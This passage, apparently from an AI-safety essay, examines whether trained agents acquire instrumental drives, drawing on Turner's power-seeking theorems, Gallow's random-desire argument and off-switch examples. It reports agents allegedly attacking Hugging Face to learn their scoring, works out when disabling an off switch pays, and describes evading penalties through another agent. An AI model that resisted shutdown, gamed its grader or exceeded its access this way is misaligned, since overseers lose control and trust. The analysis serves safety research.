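The weakest step in the argument is the one from information to everything else on Bostrom's list, partly because in most of the experiments information was the only thing an agent could usefully carry forward. AdA can take what it has learned into the next episode, but nothing it has built or collected. A bandit player can't spend its winnings on a better machine, and no choice of arm makes the block last longer. Training in these settings could not have taught an agent to hoard resources or protect itself, however useful those behaviors may be elsewhere.

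When resources helped with the task, agents learned to collect them. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys, and agents in a similar experiment collected shields, although neither earned any reward for doing so. These results show that task reward alone can lead agents to gather resources in simple games. They also show that this behavior depends heavily on the designers, who put the keys, chests and monsters in the games.

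Survival is useful to an agent only if it expects more reward from continuing than from stopping. Duan and colleagues' maze doesn't meet this condition. In new mazes of the training size, the best network lost more reward on the way to the target than it gained by getting there. It earned an average of about −1.10 in the first episode and −0.56 in the second, ignoring discounting and the small penalty for bumping into walls. If the maze had contained an off switch that ended the block with no penalty, the agent would have done better to press it immediately. Remembering the target still helped the agent because it couldn't quit, so information can be useful even to an agent that would gain nothing by surviving.

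Self-protection must also increase the agent's expected reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and after each step there is a 5% chance that someone will stop it for good. It can spend one step disabling the off switch, which earns nothing but removes the risk at once. With seven steps left, carrying on earns 6.03 on average and disabling the switch earns 6. With eight steps left, carrying on earns 6.73 on average and disabling the switch earns 7. Disabling the switch can therefore be the better choice even for an agent with no fear of being turned off, provided it has enough steps left and an action that affects whether it keeps running.

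Bostrom ties self-preservation to goals that extend into the future, though he notes that a program that can make exact copies of itself may not need any particular copy to survive. Language models usually train on tasks with a definite end. A model rewarded for finishing a long task could learn to avoid being stopped halfway, but it gets no reward for still running when the next task begins. Training that counts reward across several tasks would create an incentive to keep running from one task to the next. The model might also learn a goal that extends beyond what it was rewarded for, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did when it kept collecting keys it could not use.

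Seeking information is more closely tied to gaining access than to surviving, because an agent often needs access to find something out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so mainly to learn how they were being scored. An agent that seeks information for its task may therefore acquire other things, such as access, along the way.

### A theorem about keeping options open

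The best-known formal support for the thesis comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible in an environment the agent knows completely. They define an agent's power in a given state as the reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for discounting.

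Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway with nine rooms, choose one and stay there forever. The rewards for being off, in the hallway and in each room are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Being off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws. If the robot maximizes its long-run average reward, it switches itself off only when being off has a higher reward than all nine rooms, which happens one time in ten. If it is myopic (γ = 0), it compares being off only with standing in the hallway, and switches itself off half the time.

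The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Whenever a set of rewards makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes staying on best. Turner and colleagues use swaps like this to prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the direction with more options as favour the other. Because shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, they conclude that agents that maximise average reward will tend to avoid it.

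The conclusion depends on how we count states. If the robot could be off in nine different ways, each with its own reward, the two directions would be equally good on average and the robot would switch itself off half the time. This objection matters little for most task rewards, since a robot that is off earns nothing however it came to be off. But then the agent's reason to avoid shutdown is the reward it would earn by continuing, which can be negative, as in the maze.

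The action that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with access to three final destinations, and a more direct route leads to a state with access to only two of them. With rewards drawn as before, the first state has a power of 0.75 and the second 0.67. Yet the direct route is best for two thirds of reward functions, because the longer one is needed only when the third destination is the best.

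The theorem has little to do with exploration because it assumes the agent knows its environment completely and so has nothing to find out. We could try to extend it by counting beliefs as part of the state, as the Bellman equation for exploration does. But the proof works by moving rewards between states, so some of the rearranged reward functions would reward the agent for knowing things or for being ignorant, rather than for its task.

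Turner and colleagues give one example of a limited agent that has to learn. It can end up in five places, but the actions that lead to two of them are hidden among an enormous number of others. If rewards again range from 0 to 1, the agent earns 0.5 on average by acting at random. Once it has learned how to reach three of the places, it can earn 0.75, and if it knew how to reach all five, it could earn 0.83. Learning gives the agent more power, as we would expect from the convergence thesis. But the agent never has to choose between learning and earning reward, so the example supports only the easier half of Gallow's distinction, that knowledge is useful to have.

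Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, covers a wider range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to random ones, including some that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Its argument relies on retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, would redirect the agent to a different outcome. If most outcomes are reachable only by staying on, most settings will produce an agent that stays on.

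This fits trained agents better, but their training has to be retargetable in the relevant way. Norman and Clune's agents stayed almost still in the dark room no matter where the valuable objects were, so moving the rewards did not redirect them. The sequel's argument seems most relevant to training methods that can produce success at many different tasks, which are also the methods designers are trying to build.

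### Random goals and trained goals

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

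Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The last bias is consistent with the results of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play.

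Even the bias towards keeping her desires is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. (An agent with frozen weights may have no opportunity to change them anyway.)

Gallow doesn't apply his method to information gathering, but we can. Suppose two closed boxes hold different prizes and Sia doesn't know which is in which. She can take the nearer box unseen, or look in both and then choose. If she cares only about which prize she gets, looking is at least as good as not looking, whatever she wants. But Gallow also lets her care about any other difference between the outcomes, including whether she looked. If we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same bell curve, looking is still better for about 70% of possible desires. His method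 therefore gives information gathering a modest advantage in this case, although he sees no such advantage for cognitive enhancement. An agent that changes how it thinks can't easily predict what it will do afterwards, which leaves more to chance.

Training does not give agents random desires, but Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's case relies on our knowing nothing about what a superintelligence would want. Task reward usually depends on a few features of the outcome and not on how the agent got there. If looking doesn't reduce the reward, an agent rewarded only for the prize gets no training signal against looking, so we should expect more convergence than the 70% figure suggests. Gallow's one-off choices also leave out the main reason to gather resources, which is to have better choices later.

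But replacing random goals with trained ones also weakens the case for the rest of Bostrom's list. We can use an agent's training to help judge whether survival or extra resources were useful to it, instead of averaging over every possible goal. A model that trained on short tasks with plenty of computing power has had little reason to acquire more. One that trained to run a business for months, with reward depending on the final balance, has had good reason to keep its accounts open and its servers running. Emergent exploration suggests that agents will learn to act on such incentives when they are strong and easy enough to learn, but it doesn't show which incentives a new kind of training will contain.

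### What designers can change

An agent can learn to explore without an exploration bonus. To prevent this, designers have to make information less useful to the agent, and most ways of doing so also make the agent less useful.

A fee for information shows the trade-off most clearly. In the eleven-armed bandit with five pulls, asking first earns 9.55 more than the best plan without asking. A fee must exceed 9.55 to stop an agent that calculates correctly from asking, and the agent then earns 9.55 less than it could have without the fee. In general, the fee must exceed the value of the information, which is the task reward the agent loses by not asking.

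Shortening the task lowers the fee needed. With two pulls left, any fee above 2.35 is enough, and with one pull left, no fee is needed. But an agent trained only on tasks this short will not learn to carry out long projects, which are much of what people want agents to do. Giving no credit for later reward has a similar drawback.

Designers can also clear an agent's memory between attempts or give it a new task every time. Either change prevents the agent from using what it learned earlier, including anything about its overseers, but also prevents it from learning a user's preferences or avoiding past mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on unfamiliar games when it could keep only its own notes.

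Shortening a task after training may leave an agent investigating out of habit. Lange and Sprekeler's networks kept behaving in ways suited to the block length they had trained on, even when tested on much longer blocks. Clearing an agent's memory has a more direct effect because the agent can't use information it no longer has, although it may still spend time looking for it.

Designers can avoid the trade-off by giving the agent the information it would otherwise seek. If they tell the bandit player which arm is the target, it has no reason to ask, and earns 25 instead of 20.55. The player is then in the position of Bostrom's agent with a reliable expert to consult. Designers can supply a file's location or a user's preferences this way, but not facts they don't know themselves.

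Designers also would not want to give an agent all the information it might look for. Telling an agent how its grader works removes its reason to investigate the grader, but may help it cheat. A better approach is to grade in a way that the agent cannot exploit even if it knows how the grader works. The agent can then keep reading code and testing ideas, but gains nothing by investigating the grader.

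Forbidding the behaviour may be less reliable. In his talk, Omohundro considers giving a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own code, and suggests that it might build another agent to run the changed code instead. A penalty for looking something up leaves a similar loophole if the agent can ask another agent to look. As long as the answer is worth having, the agent has a reason to look for ways to avoid the penalty.
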